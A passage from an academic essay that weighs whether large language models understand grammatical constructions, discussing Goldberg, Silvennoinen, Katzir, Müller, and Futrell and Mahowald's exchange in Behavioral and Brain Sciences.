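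Speakers who follow the same convention can represent it differently. Polish masculine nouns have two common genitive endings, "-a" and "-u", and it is hard to state a rule for choosing between them. In an experiment with invented nouns, some Polish speakers used one ending for everything, others chose according to whether the noun referred to something animate, and others made finer distinctions of meaning. Similarly, someone who says "I don't know" may be retrieving a stored phrase or putting the words together, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone.

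Silvennoinen uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three ways of describing an information-processing system: by the task it performs and why, by the representations and steps it uses, or by the physical machinery that implements them. Construction grammarians often write as if they were describing representations and steps, but their evidence usually concerns the task, or the habits of a whole community. Silvennoinen would define a construction as "a conventional pairing of (complex) form and function", which doesn't mention what anyone has stored. Silvennoinen answers the paper's title question with "a cautious yes". Construction grammar is cognitive in that it limits what could be going on in people's minds.

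If the social view is right, it would be strange to deny that a model knows the double-object pattern just because its internal representation differs from a person's, since two people's representations may differ too. We should compare what the model does with what the community's convention requires. But the social view also strengthens the argument from "oh", because Silvennoinen thinks of constructions as something people do. A model could reproduce the convention accurately without being one of the people who keep it going.

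Some constructionists still describe constructions in terms of the mind. Goldberg, for example, now defines a construction as a cluster of imperfect memory traces that overlap because they share aspects of form, function and context. On this definition, it matters whether anything inside a model resembles such a cluster.

### Goldberg's six parallels

Goldberg at first doubted text-only models because, in her view, constructions have functions, and text alone seemed unlikely to convey them. She later changed her mind and listed six parallels between the usage-based account of human language and the GPT models of 2022 and 2023.

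| Parallel | People | GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing from compressed, imperfect records | Limited memory | Limited parameters |
| Following conventions | An inclination to do as the community does | Training to predict what people wrote |
| A network of patterns, from specific to abstract | Learned from speech, others' intentions and the world | Learned from massive amounts of text |
| Interpreting words in context | Words and situation | Preceding words only |
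| Relating separated parts of a sentence | Working memory and attention | The transformer's attention components |
| Being helpful | A natural tendency | Training on human ratings |

Some of these parallels are weak evidence that language models resemble people. Goldberg says of the first that every model compresses and generalizes, and that neural networks had done so for five decades without conversing well. The second parallel, following conventions, has different causes in people and models. In experiments where children and chimpanzees learned a sequence of steps to get a reward, only the children kept to the sequence once an easier way was evident. Goldberg thinks the children recognized a correct way of doing things. A GPT model, by contrast, follows conventions because training penalizes it for predicting anything else.

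She also grants that the models differ greatly from people. They received more text than a person could take in over a hundred lifetimes, and their attention components are far more powerful than working memory. They had no access to anything outside the text, although many later models accept images. No human being, she says, could learn a new language just by reading text or listening to the radio, "even for a billion years". She still concludes that the models evidently produce and comprehend the languages they have had enough exposure to. Her comparison is therefore better evidence that the same ability can be acquired in different ways than that models are like people.

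Goldberg's own tests of GPT-4 are less convincing, partly because she tried each prompt only once. GPT-4 correctly explained "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", one of the most famous examples in Construction Grammar. Linguists have explained the sentence in print many times, though Goldberg doubted that GPT-4's training text spelled out its meaning, since human readers don't need an explanation. In 2023, *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* reported that the translation program DeepL failed to convey in German, Italian or Turkish that the sneeze removed the foam.

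One of GPT-4's failures is more informative. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says "I can't operate: he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Goldberg gave GPT-4 a version that stated that the surgeon was the boy's adoptive father, and it answered that the surgeon was his "adopted mother". It was apparently responding to the familiar riddle rather than to the details of this version. But two of Goldberg's colleagues made the same mistake, so a failure like this doesn't by itself show that a reader lacks understanding.

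### What each doubt can show

The amount of training text matters a great deal for the first conclusion, because a model that needed thousands of childhoods' worth of language to learn a pattern is poor evidence that one childhood's worth is enough. It matters for the second only because the answer to a test question may already have been in the training text, as may have happened with GPT-4 and the cappuccino. Researchers can guard against this by inventing words, as Bonial and colleagues did with "glempkit".

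The size of language models is a weaker reason to doubt that they understand language. Katzir (2023) remarks in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that a model with about 100 billion parameters is unlikely to be very insightful, and that at that complexity one might simply use a living child as the model. This is a fair criticism of language models as explanations of human cognition. But a living child is at least as complex and does understand language, so complexity can't be a reason to deny that a model does.

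The other worry about size is that a large model will memorize instead of generalizing. Statisticians used to expect this of any model with enough parameters to store its training data. Futrell and Mahowald describe a discovery from the late 2010s, called double descent, that contradicts this expectation. As a network is made larger, its errors on new data fall, then rise as it begins to memorize, then fall again once it is well beyond the size needed to memorize everything. A likely reason is that the training procedure favours simple solutions even when complicated ones are available. A model large enough to memorize its training data may therefore still generalize, though double descent doesn't show that any particular model has done so.

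The doubt about cognitive plausibility rests on several differences between models and human learners, and some bear more on understanding than others. A transformer's superhuman memory for earlier words makes it a poor model of a human reader, but that would be an odd reason to say it doesn't understand what it reads. Splitting words without regard to their prefixes would matter if the model failed to learn what "hyper-" means, which researchers can test. A more serious difference is that a model trained only on text doesn't share a situation with the speakers. It therefore has less evidence about what they intend, and on some philosophical views its words can't refer to anything. But this is a much weaker objection to the claim that a model has mastered the form of a construction or knows what the construction contributes to a sentence.

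### Whether a transformer is a blank slate

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues try to use the models' cognitive implausibility to support the usage-based account. They say that the transformer's design is based on neither language nor the human mind and that its parameters start out random, and they conclude that models "are, in fact, a blank slate". If so, whatever grammar a model has must have come from the text it was trained on.

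The chapter mentions Tal Linzen and Marco Baroni's objection that models have an internal architecture, and that changing it changes what the models learn about language. It replies that any physical learner, including a person, has some architecture, so nothing could be a blank slate by this standard.

If nothing is a blank slate, a transformer isn't one either, so anyone who gives that reply concedes the objection. Starting with random parameters doesn't make a network a blank slate, because two networks with different designs can both start that way and learn different things from the same text. Every set of examples is compatible with more than one rule, so a learner that generalizes must favour some rules over others, a preference called an inductive bias. Futrell and Mahowald say it makes no sense to ask what a learner without an inductive bias could learn from data, just as nobody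 can judge how close a runner will get to the finish without knowing where the runner started.

They cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues that shows such a bias. The researchers trained networks on English-like text in which the subject was always right next to the verb. The networks could have learned that a verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the noun just before it, since both rules fitted every sentence. When tested on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the networks preferred "is" to "are", as people do. Because the training text fitted both rules, something about the networks or their training must have led them to the first.

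The transformer's design probably also owes something to language. As the chapter itself explains, engineers introduced attention to improve machine translation, because earlier systems had to compress a whole sentence into a single vector. Ambridge and Blything say that software engineers made hundreds of decisions about how models are built and how they learn, and that other decisions would have made the models match human judgements better or worse.

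The usage-based account doesn't require learners to be blank slates, however. Constructionists already accept that children bring general abilities to the task, so they need only show that a learner can succeed without a bias specific to grammar. The bias towards simple solutions is plausibly general. Futrell and Mahowald add that researchers have repeatedly built grammatical structure into networks, which helped the networks learn from somewhat less text but left them far behind children. This argument supports the usage-based account better than the claim about blank slates does, although engineers may have selected designs whose general biases happen to suit language especially well.

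### Whether a model can be a theory

Ambridge and Blything make the boldest claim about what models can teach linguists, writing that "the model is the theory". They argue that a good theory should explain known facts and make testable predictions about new ones, and that theories stated in words are too vague to predict how acceptable a particular sentence will sound.

Even statistical preemption, which Ambridge and Blything consider unusually precise, requires researchers to decide which uses of a verb to count. To predict how bad "laughed him" will sound, a researcher has to compare how often people hear it with how often they hear "made him laugh", and so has to decide whether "She laughed him out of town" counts. For "drop", the choice is whether to count "dropped the price" and "dropped a hint" along with "dropped the ball". A language model gives numerical predictions without anyone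 making these decisions, and GPT-3's were very close to people's judgements. Ambridge and Blything add that models are a version of the construction-based approach, "though only very loosely".

In *Large Language Models*, a reply published in *Zeitschrift für Sprachwissenschaft*, Müller (2025) says that a theory contains statements that explain something, whereas a trained network may reject "laughed him" without our learning why it is wrong. He also accuses Ambridge and Blything of confusing the network with the computer code that produces it. We don't know what the trained network does, even though we know what the code does.

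Müller then imagines that engineers build a perfect replica of someone's brain. It would judge sentences exactly as that person does, but linguists would know no more about language than before. A reviewer had already raised a similar objection to Ambridge and Blything, pointing out that English speakers can judge sentences but are not theories. They replied that people designed language models, and that the design decisions amount to a theory of how language is learned. Müller thinks the decisions behind an artificial brain would reflect a theory of brains, not a theory of language.

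He seems right that accurate predictions are not enough for a theory. But his example also shows that being a theory has little to do with understanding language. The replica would presumably understand language as well as the person it copied, even though it would not be a theory.

Müller goes on to deny that models understand. He finds it surprising that construction grammarians praise them, after years of telling other linguists that nobody can learn a language without a connection to the real world. His example is a man who hammers a nail "into the wall" or "into the floor". A reader can tell that the nail is horizontal in the wall and vertical in the floor, but Müller says a text-only model can't learn this unless the text states it. This claim is too strong, because a model could combine what it has read about walls, floors and hammering. Müller does think models can help linguistics,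 because they can serve as experimental subjects that never get tired and their success makes it more plausible that children need no innate grammar.

Katzir was answering the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach, and makes four main objections to treating models as theories of human language:

- **Learning.** English speakers accept a sentence about "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about". They reject the version in which John will talk to Ed "about his new idea", because only one half of the description then has a gap for "the person". In April 2023, GPT-4 preferred the bad version, despite having read far more English than any child hears.
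- **Patterns across languages.** No known language has a word like "every" or "most", say "gleeb", such that "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. Nothing in a model's design would explain this.
- **Knowledge and performance.** People often misread "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang" but get it right if they have more time. When GPT-3.5 failed and was told to think longer, it failed again.
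- **Grammatical and likely.** GPT-4 thought that "are" was a better continuation than "destroys" after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". "Are" is more common, but the duck is singular.

The third objection is out of date, since GPT-5 interpreted misleading sentences much better when it reasoned for longer. The fourth rests on a real difference between probability and grammaticality. By Futrell and Mahowald's figures, GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence has rarer words. But they argue that researchers can control for this by comparing "is" and "are" in the same context, and GPT-2 then usually assigns the grammatical verb a higher probability.

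The first two objections are stronger, and better models wouldn't remove them. Katzir says that a future GPT might well get the examples right after training on even more text, but this wouldn't show that it learns as children do. He accepts that a model could make all the distinctions people make and still be very different from us. These are objections to models as theories of people, and they don't settle whether a model understands.

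### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

Futrell and Mahowald defend a middle position. They think models are good evidence that gradual, usage-based learning can work, but not a complete theory of language. They don't think the success of models settles the argument between schools of linguistics, and they decline to judge whether models understand.

Futrell and Mahowald also have an answer to the comparison with jet engines. They expect some convergence between language models and people, because a problem with many competing demands may have only a few solutions, so very different systems are likely to arrive at similar ones. Sorting a list of numbers, by contrast, can be done in scores of ways, and two programs that do it may have little in common. Vision seems to be a problem with few solutions. When engineers trained a network to recognize objects, its early layers came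 to detect edges, as cells in the visual cortex do, and its later layers resembled later stages of visual processing in primate brains.

It is uncertain how far this extends to language. GPT-2 and a similar-sized Pythia model assigned very similar probabilities to people's answers but computed them differently from layer to layer, so there is probably more than one way to predict words well. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that the evidence is less clear than for vision, and that models still need orders of magnitude more language than children do.

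The journal published 25 commentaries with the article, and several reject its optimism. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models "useless for linguistics", partly because they are probabilistic. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* argues that models often learn unnatural languages as easily as real ones. According to the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips use Marr's distinction to argue that a machine's probabilities can't fully explain how people predict words. Dingemanse and Cuskley (2026), in *For robust research, center values, not technology*, warn linguists against treating any new technology as a cure-all. Lupyan, by contrast, calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how well they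 fit one theory of language.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that many critics make one of two mistakes. Some assume that models can't be linguistically competent because, like much simpler programs from decades ago, they are statistical and learn from strings of words. Others assume that research on language models can't teach linguists more than it has as of 2026. The first point is a good answer to anyone who dismisses models just for being probabilistic, but it doesn't answer the commentary on unnatural languages, which concerns what models learn easily.
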